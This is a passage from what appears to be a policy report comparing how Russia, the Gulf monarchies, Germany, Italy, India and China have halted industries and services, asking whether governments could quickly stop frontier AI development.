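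Apple and Google had removed the app that summer, along with others from VK. Sostav's *WhatsApp Grows Its Russian Audience for the First Time in a Year* (2026) suggests the removals may have helped WhatsApp, whose Android audience rose by 1.7 percent in July and 4.4 percent in August before falling by 0.5 percent in September. Experts quoted in the article also think users had found ways around the block. SecurityLab, a Russian technology site, reported in July that Instagram and Discord, which Russia had blocked years earlier, were also growing there, and faster than Telegram and WhatsApp.

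The block therefore changed which app most people open first, but about 35 million people a day still used Telegram in June. CNews' *Advertisers Increase Their Telegram Budgets* (2026) reports that companies spent more on Telegram advertising even after the competition authority ruled such advertising illegal, because officials had not begun to fine anyone.

### Shutdowns and the fight over VPNs

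When filtering is too slow or too precise, the state can switch off mobile internet. It first did this in the North Caucasus, during protests in Ingushetia in 2018 and after a mob went looking for Israeli passengers at Makhachkala airport in 2023, according to ISDP (2026), a Swedish institute. Since 2025 the FSB has ordered operators to cut service for days at a time in regions across Russia, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. In March 2026 Moscow had an outage of nearly three weeks. VPNs can't get round a shutdown, but it also stops card payments and taxi apps.

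Since 2017 Russian law has required VPN services to block sites that Russia bans, but individuals may still legally use a VPN. Roskomnadzor has restricted hundreds of VPNs. *Two phones and an app* (Osborn, 2026) reports that Russians downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier. By April at least 40 percent of Russians used a VPN, according to OSW.

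Officials then turned to Russian websites, which they can punish. In April more than 20 of them, including the government services portal, Sberbank and the online retailers Ozon and Wildberries, began blocking visitors who had a VPN switched on. Wildberries' traffic fell by 10 percent around the same time. A law passed in June bans Russian hosting companies from renting servers to VPN services.

The draft budget for the next three years sets aside a record 60bn roubles (roughly $700m) for filtering. The digital ministry has proposed using AI to make VPN blocking 95 percent effective, while a draft national AI plan aims to help block up to 70 percent of VPN services. The Moscow Times' *Authorities Plan Mass VPN Blocking with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a company's private network or a voice call looks much like a banned VPN to a filter, and that blocking a business by mistake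 does more harm than missing a household. Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* reports that in late October the ministry was considering a blunter method, which would send all foreign traffic through the filters and cap how much each person can use. VPN servers are mostly abroad, so VPN users would reach the cap first.

Officials also want to raise the financial requirements for broadband providers. OSW expects this to push out the small and medium-sized firms that hold about 30 percent of the market, leaving five large ones that the state fully controls. This would give the regulator fewer companies to watch, as the closure of China's lending platforms did there.

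### What control has cost

The largest loss was probably people. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the workforce, had left that year. He said most of them still worked for Russian companies. Many were fleeing the war and the draft rather than the state's control over their employers. The government tried to keep others by exempting them from military service and subsidizing their mortgages.

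Russia also lost its chip suppliers. In 2022 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors, and Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, stopped selling to the country. Russian factories are about two decades behind and can't replace either company. Traders still bring in restricted chips through third countries, at higher prices.

The internet restrictions brought complaints from people who rarely criticize the Kremlin. In a survey by Russia's main business lobby, 85 percent of companies called the effects on their operations "critical" or "significant". The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026) describes people going back to cash and paper maps, and includes regional governors and pro-war reporters among the critics. The Telegram block deprived soldiers at the front of a tool they relied on, and it also hurt state propaganda. In late March, pro-government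 channels lost about 40 percent of their views, while opposition channels lost only 17 percent because their readers were more likely to have VPNs.

Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1 percent in February to 65.6 percent in April, according to the state pollster, though prices, taxes and the war contributed too. In April he told lawmakers that relying only on bans was "counterproductive". Mikhail Komin, a researcher at CEPA, notes that the government then delayed a fee for foreign internet traffic until the autumn and postponed a compulsory register of phones indefinitely, while police searched and arrested protest organizers.

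This easing lasted about as long as the election campaign. Ten VPN services reported tighter blocking within days of September's parliamentary vote, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). OSW had predicted in April that Putin would not change course because he puts regime security ahead of the economy. China retreated much further from its crackdown on platform companies, perhaps because its leaders never saw Alibaba's sales as a threat to their survival.

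### Russia's AI developers

Most of Russia's large language models come from Sber, as Sberbank now calls itself, which makes GigaChat, and Yandex, which makes YandexGPT. The state owns just over half of Sber, and Yandex's owners depend on the Kremlin's approval, so both companies would almost certainly obey an order to stop building models.

The Russian state has not ordered its technology firms to halt, pause or redirect their work on AI. It has mostly encouraged AI, with a voluntary code of ethics from 2021 and experimental zones where companies can test products under looser rules. It also did not quickly cut Russians off from foreign models. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested more than 59,000 servers in Russia that look up web addresses. It found no nationwide block in April 2024 on the AI sites it checked, though some providers blocked the page for Meta's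 model, Llama.

A shortage of computing power limits Yandex and Sber more than regulation does. In 2021, before the sanctions, Yandex's three biggest supercomputers had fewer than 4,000 of Nvidia's best chips between them, and Sber's newest had about 800. Both companies have surely added more since, but Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000. The shortage makes it attractive to build on other countries' models. Yandex built the top model it released in February 2025 on the published parameters of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. But Sber says it trained its largest open model, released that November, from scratch.

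Moscow could therefore halt Russian AI development fairly easily, but this would not slow the American companies that lead the frontier or the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. It also cannot control what former Russian companies do abroad. When Yandex's parent sold the Russian business, it kept a cloud computing unit that became Nebius, which rents out AI chips from data centres outside Russia. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4bn, more than three times what the buyers had paid for Yandex's Russian business.

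## How do the Gulf monarchies steer their technology sectors?

In the Gulf monarchies, ruling families and state funds founded the leading technology companies, finance them and chair their boards. The monarchies therefore seldom need to gain control by steering companies to trusted buyers, as Moscow did with Russia's big internet companies. A ruler can redirect one of these companies through an investment decision, without a fine or an investigation.

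### Control by ownership

The most powerful figure in Gulf technology is probably Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. He chairs G42, the country's main AI company, founded in 2018. Bloomberg (2024) reports that his private firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent and owns most of a listed conglomerate then worth $250bn.

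In 2024 G42 and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala set up MGX to invest in AI, according to The Circuit's *The Daily Circuit*. Tahnoon also chairs MGX. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) calls it a sovereign wealth fund, while *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, says that Tahnoon owns and controls it. The state's money is hard to separate from the family's, but Tahnoon makes the decisions in either case.

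In 2026, MGX co-led investment rounds of $30bn for Anthropic and $122bn for OpenAI, then closed a $49bn fund in July. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's profit on Anthropic at $20bn after Anthropic listed its shares that autumn.

The ruling family can reassign control as easily as it can reassign money. In early 2026 Abu Dhabi moved ADQ, a state fund that Tahnoon had chaired, into a new holding company under the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled. The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds* lists 25 investment companies and platforms in the new portfolio, with more than 250 subsidiaries.

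Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 he launched Humain, an AI company that builds data centres and develops an Arabic language model called Allam. The PIF backs Humain, and the state oil company, Aramco, has a 49 percent stake. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund created an AI company, Qai, in December 2025 and announced a $20bn data-centre venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield.

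Boardroom decisions leave little public record, so outsiders mostly learn of a change of direction when foreigners are involved. The best-documented case is G42's break with its Chinese suppliers.

### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

G42 used to buy servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company that the United States has blacklisted. It worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI and owned about $100m of shares in ByteDance. Its investment arm, 42XFund, had $10bn and an office in Shanghai. *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology* (Soliman, 2024) explains that Chinese companies were attractive because they charged less and were more willing to share their intellectual property.

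American officials feared that China would use G42 to obtain advanced technology and Americans' genetic data. In 2023 G42 reached a confidential understanding with the US Commerce Department. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that the company agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties.

That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that the company would phase out Huawei equipment. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying that G42 could not "do much more" with its earlier Chinese partners if it wanted closer relations with American ones. In January 2024, the chairman of a congressional committee on China still urged the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42. The next month he welcomed the news that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, according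 to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

In April 2024 G42 was rewarded with a $1.5bn investment from Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding agreement on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and checks on customers, which they had drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

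42XFund had announced that it no longer had any investments in China, but in July 2024 Bloomberg's sources said that it still held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. They also said that an Abu Dhabi firm called Lunate now managed the fund. Lunate is also part of Tahnoon's business empire, so Tahnoon kept the holdings that G42 had given up.

G42's change of equipment is harder to fake than a transfer of shares between two companies with the same owner, because Microsoft's engineers would presumably notice Huawei servers in a data centre they were helping to run. Xiao also had a commercial reason to switch, since he told the Financial Times that Chinese companies were not leaders in AI. But G42 kept its Chinese partners until Washington threatened it, so the threat was probably decisive.

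G42 therefore changed direction within about a year, in effect on the order of a foreign government. Tahnoon's control made it easy for the company to obey, and also let him keep the Chinese assets in another part of his business.

### What the American chip licences allow

No Gulf country makes advanced AI chips, and since 2023 American companies have generally needed a licence from the Commerce Department to ship them there. The terms have become much easier:

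| Date | Who benefits | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, for its data centres in the UAE | Chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, as above | Chips equal to another 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s each, or the equivalent |
| July 2026 | The UAE government, G42 and approved American companies in the UAE | AI chips without a licence |

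The Microsoft figures come from Microsoft. The US Commerce Department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that the 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and it promised continuing checks. Barnett estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips in one cluster could be enough for a serious attempt at training a frontier model.

Even so, the November approval was a modest start. A preliminary deal in May 2025 had envisaged 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, and the approval covered about a third of G42's share for one year.

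The July 2026 rule made the UAE the first Arab country to join a group of America's most trusted trading partners, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The department also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

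Senate Democrats suspect another motive. Their report says that a company associated with Tahnoon bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500m four days before Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing can't prove that the investment bought the policy, and the war gave Washington a separate reason for it. Whatever the motive, the United States would now have to change a rule before it could stop shipments to G42, which it used to be able to do by refusing a licence.

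### The data centres and the war with Iran

The biggest project in the region is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 leads. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30bn, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

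The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the Stargate site, which is near an air base that American troops use.

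The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that after the attacks the authorities now expect to spread most of the project across the country instead of building it on a single campus of 26 square kilometres. They are considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, and adding air defences. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

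The UAE is dispersing its data centres to protect them from a foreign government. China's Bitcoin miners also dispersed their machines, but they did so to hide them from the Chinese authorities. The Emirati authorities should have little trouble finding the data centres because they planned the sites themselves. Foreign inspectors would find it harder to check whether the UAE was honouring an international pause, especially at sites that also hold military data.

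Construction never stopped for long. By December 2026 G42 had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 MW are 4 percent of the planned total, and engineers still had to commission the equipment.

Saudi Arabia is further from its goal. Humain plans more than 6 GW of data-centre capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf Data-Centre Projects Move Ahead Despite the Risks of War* (2026). In October it announced an 84 MW expansion with Nvidia, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667m. Of that, $373m is for grid connections that could serve 1 GW, and $293m is for chips that will use only about 25 MW, according to Nexithon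 Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

At that price, the chips for 6 GW would cost about $70bn. Humain can't expect the Saudi state to pay for all of it, because the kingdom is cutting its spending. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and looking for billions in new capital. MGX has also turned to outside investors for the first time, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). Outside shareholders are unlikely to outvote a ruling family, but they would make an abrupt change of direction more expensive, because the family would need to raise money from them again.

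### NEOM and the limits on internet calls

Saudi Arabia has shown that it can cut back a prestige project when money runs short. In 2017 the crown prince announced NEOM, a development zone on the Red Sea coast with a planned investment of $500bn. Its centrepiece, The Line, was planned as a city 170 km long between two mirrored walls. In 2024 officials cut their forecast of The Line's 2030 population from 1.5 million to fewer than 300,000, and expected to complete only 2.4 km of it by then. The PIF wrote about $8bn off the value of its giant construction projects that year. By early 2026 planners were reportedly redesigning NEOM on a much smaller scale, with data centres as one of its main uses.

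The crown prince had staked his reputation on The Line, but Saudi leaders still dropped it when the kingdom's oil income could not cover its cost. The project was easy to stop because the state owned and funded it, and there were hardly any residents or customers to object. Even so, officials continued for years after outside engineers had begun to doubt the plan. NEOM is good evidence that Saudi leaders can abandon something they prize, but it provides little evidence of whether they would do so because of a danger that had not yet harmed them.

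The Gulf states can't steer foreign services such as WhatsApp through ownership, so they use ordinary restrictions. For many years, people in the UAE have been able to send WhatsApp messages but not make WhatsApp calls on a normal connection. Only licensed operators may offer internet calls. The state controls the two main telecoms companies, which block unlicensed services and have sold subscriptions to approved ones. During the pandemic, the regulator allowed Zoom and Microsoft Teams so that people could work and study from home.

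The restriction has lasted far longer than most Chinese campaigns, probably because it takes little effort to maintain. Blocking is automatic, and network operators have gained revenue from it. Many residents get round the restriction with VPNs, although using one to commit an offence can bring a heavy fine.

The limits also pushed people towards apps that the state could monitor. Russia later tried to do the same with MAX. In 2019, a free app called ToTok let people make calls that they could not make on WhatsApp. American intelligence agencies identified it as a tool that the Emirati government used to track users' movements and conversations. The Senate Democrats' report says Xiao ran ToTok before he led G42.

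### What could a Gulf halt stop?

The UAE's leaders could quickly halt frontier AI work in their country. It has few large data centres, they depend on a power grid the state controls, and a company under Tahnoon builds many of them. These data centres have almost none of the features that let Bitcoin miners survive China's ban.

Under the 2025 plan, American companies would get four-fifths of the chips sent to the UAE, and they could move their work to data centres elsewhere as space became available. If the UAE ordered a halt, it would slow them for a while and damage its relations with Washington. The United States could also stop the Gulf's expansion on its own by ending chip exports, and the UAE has promised not to turn to China instead.

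The engineers could leave too. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population, and Microsoft's almost 1,000 employees there come from 40 countries. The government can cancel a foreign engineer's residence visa, but it can't stop that engineer from doing the same job in California. China has more control over its own researchers, some of whom have had to hand in their passports.

The Gulf also has no leading developer of frontier models to restrain. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has released the Falcon family of open-weight models, and G42 has developed an Arabic model with the American chip company Cerebras. Stopping all this work might deprive Arabic speakers of useful products, but it would hardly affect frontier AI development. Anyone who had already downloaded Falcon could keep using it.

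The Gulf monarchies get more influence abroad from their investments than from their AI models, though less than headlines suggest. Ya Libnan, citing the data company Dealroom, reports that AI companies raised $416.6bn in the first half of 2026. MGX's entire $49bn fund equals about 12 percent of that. If MGX sold its shares in Anthropic, another investor would buy them and Anthropic would keep the money it had already raised.

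Refusing to join future rounds would hurt more, particularly if several Gulf funds did it together. In November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a round of $20bn to $30bn with funds in the region (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A boycott could reduce the amount raised in such a round or make the capital more expensive. But the funds would also give up the kind of profit that MGX has just made on Anthropic, in an industry that Gulf rulers hope will help to replace oil. Tahnoon could order G42 to stop training a model, but he can't order OpenAI or Anthropic to do so, because MGX is only one of their many investors.

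## Can democracies stop an industry as quickly?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so an order to stop would have to come from a democracy, not a Gulf ruler. Governments in Germany, Italy and India have sometimes acted about as fast as Beijing by ordering an activity to stop and leaving the courts to review the order afterwards. Democracies have a reputation for restraining companies slowly partly because officials often have to persuade a judge first, as in the American suit against Google.

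### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

Germany began shutting down working reactors on 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima disaster and the same day China froze approvals of new ones. Chancellor Angela Merkel had announced that the seven oldest would close for three months. Electricity Forum's *Germany shutting down pre-1980 reactors* reports that the government acted by decree because the operators had not agreed.

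The order to shut down seven German reactors came from a deal between federal and state politicians, as Lang and Lang (2016) explain in *EnBW*. State ministries carried it out without consulting the operators or taking independent advice on the plants' safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already out of service and never restarted. Together the eight could supply 8.3 gigawatts.

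Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier. It now made the closures permanent and planned to shut the other nine reactors by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

The power company RWE closed its Biblis nuclear plant as ordered and then sued. In January 2014 Germany's highest administrative court upheld a ruling in RWE's favour, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reports that the state of Hesse had broken the law by failing to consult RWE before ordering the closure. RWE could then seek damages but not reopen the plant.

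EnBW, which owned two of the other reactors, did not go to court at the time. It later sued for €261m and lost in 2016 because it had waited, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*. The court said an immediate challenge would have postponed the shutdown, Industrial Info reports. The government was therefore able to act quickly partly because companies chose to obey. EnBW may have had a political reason to obey, since the state of Baden-Württemberg owned 45 percent of it.

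In December 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the law that made the closures permanent. It rejected the companies' argument that the government had expropriated them, but Fox News reports that the court found them entitled to "appropriate" compensation. According to Seed Daily, they had reportedly sought about €20bn. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4bn.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

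On 20 March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, received a report of a breach that had exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Ten days later the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew the service at once, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023).

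The regulator published its terms on 12 April in the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of them:

- It had to explain to people, before they signed up, how ChatGPT used personal data.
- It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", a category in European data law.
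- It had to let people correct or erase false information about themselves and object to the use of their data in training, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
- It had to ask users' ages and turn away those who said they were under 18.

OpenAI also had to run a publicity campaign and introduce a proper age-verification system by the end of September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April (Fortune, 2023), while the regulator continued its investigation.

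Italy's block left OpenAI free to keep developing its models, so it is weak evidence about halting AI research. According to Freshfields' *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted*, the block applied only to visitors with Italian internet addresses. A VPN can supply a foreign address, so the restriction on access was limited too.

### India's ban on Chinese apps

Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops on 15 and 16 June 2020, according to Governance Now's *Why TikTok, other apps were banned*. Two weeks later, India blocked 59 apps, including TikTok and Alibaba's UC Browser. The Press Information Bureau's *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps* (2020) gives threats to national security and public order as the reason, and an existing law on blocking online content as the legal basis. That law's rules let the government act before hearing from the companies in an emergency.

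TikTok had millions of Indian users and little reason to expect the ban. In March a minister had told parliament that "there is no such proposal", according to The Wire's *India Bans TikTok, UC Browser and 57 Other Chinese Apps*. The Business Standard's *India to impose permanent ban on 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok* reports that the government later moved to make the ban permanent.

### India's ban on money games

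Rummy, poker and fantasy sports played for money were a $2.3bn industry in India in 2024, according to Business Today's *Real-money gaming ban backfires?* (2026). Parliament banned them on 21 August 2025, and the president signed the law the next day. LexisNexis' *242 'illegal betting and gambling' sites blocked* (2026) describes the law as a surprise that the government pushed through parliament in days. Indian courts had long treated games of skill more leniently than games of chance, but the law bans both if players stake money.

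Most major platforms began disabling payments on 1 September, 11 days after the vote (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2026, *Behavioural Reallocation after the Online Gaming Ban*). The law did not take effect until 1 May 2026 (Supreme Court Observer, *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*). The companies stopped eight months before they had to, probably because they feared the consequences of carrying on. Chinese companies stop for much the same reason after a summons.

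The parent company of A23, one of the platforms, sued within a week of the president signing the law. Two days later a Karnataka court refused to suspend the law, according to One Law Street. The Supreme Court then took over all the challenges, but in December it postponed the hearing even though the industry had pleaded for urgency (Fazal, 2025, *SC flags need for three judge bench*). In late November 2026, Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) found the legal businesses still shut and their owners still arguing in court.

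The companies' prospects look poor. In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld separate state bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka. It reasoned that "public order", which states may protect, covers social and economic disturbances as well as riots (Shrivastava, *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To 'Public Order'*, 2026). In October it refused to review that decision (Tupikova, *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*, 2026). The court also upheld demands for more than 1.5trn rupees (roughly $17bn) in back taxes (webindia123, *Online gaming firms move Supreme Court seeking review of verdict*, 2026). That is about seven times the industry's size in 2024.

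Many players moved to foreign sites. Banerjee and Banerjee surveyed 3,000 people who had played for money before the ban, and found that the share using offshore platforms rose from 67.6 to 85.6 percent. They recruited respondents through referrals and an existing database, so the sample may have included unusually keen players. A communications consultancy supported the project. Two-thirds of these players were using offshore sites before the ban, so it enlarged an existing market. The survey doesn't establish whether the players gambled more or less money in total.

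The Indian government had blocked 7,800 betting sites by January 2026. Telangana Today's *Supreme Court to hear challenges against Online Gaming Act* (2026) reports that a campaign group has given the Supreme Court a list of 2,000 apps that it says were offering betting despite the law. Outlook India's *The Fake Court Orders Behind India's 129-Betting Website Ban* (2026) reports that officials blocked 129 sites based on forged court orders. Officials can evidently block a site without much checking, but the operator can reopen it at a new address.

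### How do these stops compare with China's?

| | Time to effect | Legal route | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors, 2011 | 5 to 7 days after the disaster | Political deal, then orders from state ministries | Permanent |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Under two weeks after the breach report | Regulator's emergency order | Four weeks |
| Chinese apps in India, 2020 | Two weeks after the border clash | Ministry's emergency order | Government moved to make it permanent |
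| Money games in India, 2025 | 11 days after parliament's vote | New law | More than a year, with a ruling pending |

China is not clearly faster than democracies at stopping an industry. Its tutoring ban took effect the day it was issued, but the tutoring company TAL kept teaching school subjects for another five months. Germany closed working reactors about as quickly as China stopped approving new ones. But China's campaigns were much larger. Its tutoring business was more than 40 times the size of India's money-gaming industry, and its platform crackdown reached companies in many fields at once.

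How completely a government can stop an activity seems to depend more on the activity than on the government. Nobody can run a nuclear reactor in secret, so Germany's closures were complete. India shut down its legal gaming companies but could hardly reach the operators that remained, and China had the same problem after it banned tutoring. Players can get around gaming limits in both countries, Chinese children by using an adult's account and Indian adults by using a foreign website.

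Elections can bring in a government that lifts a restraint, but leaders who stay in power can also reverse course. Merkel's government overturned the nuclear phase-out that its predecessor had ordered in 2002, then brought in a faster one after Fukushima. China's leaders backed away from their platform crackdown without any change of government. Italy's block on ChatGPT was short because OpenAI could satisfy the regulator's demands, whereas German utilities could offer nothing that would have made their reactors acceptable to the public.

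The democracies' orders had side effects. RWE said that closing Biblis cost it more than €1bn in 2011 alone. The Indian ban cut off as many as 100 million players, according to an opinion article in Business Today (2026). China's platform campaign did far more damage to investors, partly because they could not tell which company the government would punish next. The German and Italian orders named their targets, and OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do to return to Italy, whereas the CAC explained far less in Didi's case.

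Germany left nuclear power and Italy got the changes it had demanded, so both achieved their immediate aims. India's app ban removed TikTok from the market. India's gaming law was meant to curb addiction and financial ruin, but there is little sign so far that it has done either. The law was also meant to encourage games without stakes, but the new regulator had registered no games by September 2026, according to Business Standard's *No online game registered under new law, 201 complaints received* (2026).

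### What does democracy change?

Companies in a democracy have a stronger right to advance notice, though governments in a hurry may ignore it. RWE, TikTok and India's gaming companies all had little or no warning. Unlike a company in China, RWE could later get a court to rule that the government had acted unlawfully.

The right to appeal did little to slow these stops. Judges in India declined to suspend the gaming law, and the German rulings came too late to save any reactors. But EnBW's case suggests that a company could delay a similar order for months by suing on the first day. A Chinese company could not expect to delay an order from the country's leadership this way.

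Compensation depends on the country's law and on the industry. Germany's utilities eventually won some, while India's gaming companies have so far received none and have been sent a tax bill. A democratic government that must pay for what it closes has a reason to hesitate before closing an industry as valuable as AI.

Companies in a democracy can also campaign openly against a ban. Indian executives and lawyers argued for years that prohibition would send players offshore, but they still lost. Mann's view that democracies are feeble against powerful groups may explain why other industries fare better. TikTok and OpenAI were foreign companies in the countries that blocked them, and India's gaming business was small. Germany's utilities were powerful enough to win longer lives for their reactors in 2010, but they lost those extensions within days of a disaster that brought large protests.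 None of the three governments closed its country's most valuable industry, which Washington would have to do to stop frontier AI.

These examples are also famous because the orders took effect. Democratic governments fail more publicly than China's, so some of the orders that were blocked or delayed are easy to find. Indian high courts had struck down earlier state bans on games of skill, delaying those bans for years. In 2024 the United States passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

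## What means does Beijing have to stop or slow frontier AI?

If Beijing ordered Chinese companies to stop building frontier AI, no court would delay the order and no company could campaign openly against it. To enforce the order, officials would still need control over the chips, electricity, money and people that the work depends on, and a way to check that the work had stopped.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

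| Input | The state's hold | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Officials can tell companies which chips to buy and stop imports at the border | Smuggled chips, and chips that companies rent abroad |
| Electricity | State-owned companies run the grid | Sites with their own power supply |
| Data centres | Large projects need official approval, and inspectors can visit them | Local governments that want to keep them busy |
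| Capital | State funds finance many start-ups, and regulators can block foreign investors | Big companies can pay from their own profits |
| A few hundred skilled people | Officials can stop them from leaving the country and give orders to their employers | People who already work abroad |

Electricity is probably the input that the state controls most firmly. One of Nvidia's top chips from 2023 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Barnett estimates that a training cluster has 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which would need roughly 14 to 140 megawatts. A grid company can easily find such a customer and cut it off the same day.

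But an electricity meter can't reliably show what the chips are computing. A company may use the same data centre to train a new model and to answer customers' questions, and Chinese doctors and hotels already use DeepSeek's models. To stop the training without cutting off these users, officials would have to trust the companies' records or send in inspectors who could understand them. As with Linyi's factories, a complete shutdown would be much easier to verify than a slowdown.

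Beijing's task is easier because it has few companies to watch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts 22 Chinese companies that have signed at least one version of the industry's voluntary safety commitments. Probably fewer than that train models near the frontier. After fining Alibaba, regulators summoned more than 22 companies.

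### Rules on release and rules on training

China's main AI regulation, the Interim Measures of 2023, applies when a company offers a generative AI service to the public. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must first register it with the internet regulator, the CAC, and pass a security assessment. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 risks that the assessment covers, which concern banned content, discrimination, unfair business practices, individual rights and unreliable answers. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

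The first draft, from April 2023, was much stricter. Singer and Sheehan describe it as requiring "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no model trained on internet text could achieve. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final text of July 2023 adopted many of them.

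The most important change narrowed the rules' scope. Teng (2023) reports that the final rules cover only programs available to the public and leave out research and development. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum thought this might show that Beijing believed in an AI race and wanted to stay competitive. A company can therefore train a model of any size, and use it internally, without registering it. The rules did delay products, since Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to everyone until the end of August 2023, but Baidu could train better versions while it waited.

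Later rules mostly take the same approach. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and hidden data in the file. In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the article first provides for state support for AI research, data and compute, then calls for better ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and oversight. It sets no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop.

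An older system of ethics reviews for science and technology, which the government completed in autumn 2023, requires reviews during research and development for certain uses of AI. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, published that year, noted that officials had yet to clarify how the system would work.

Officials can also act against a developer on other grounds, such as its handling of data. According to InternetUA's *China Restricts Travel by AI Specialists and Their Families* (2026), the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading developer, in September 2026 over suspected transfers of users' queries involving Anthropic's model Claude. The CAC used a data investigation to keep Didi from signing up customers for 18 months, and it could do the same to an AI company without any law on training.

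### The AI law in preparation

China has no general AI law. The government put off plans for one after ChatGPT appeared, when it was more worried about falling behind. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then avoided issuing new binding laws and worked through TC260, a technical committee that writes standards. Many of TC260's documents, including its practice guides, are advice that companies may ignore.

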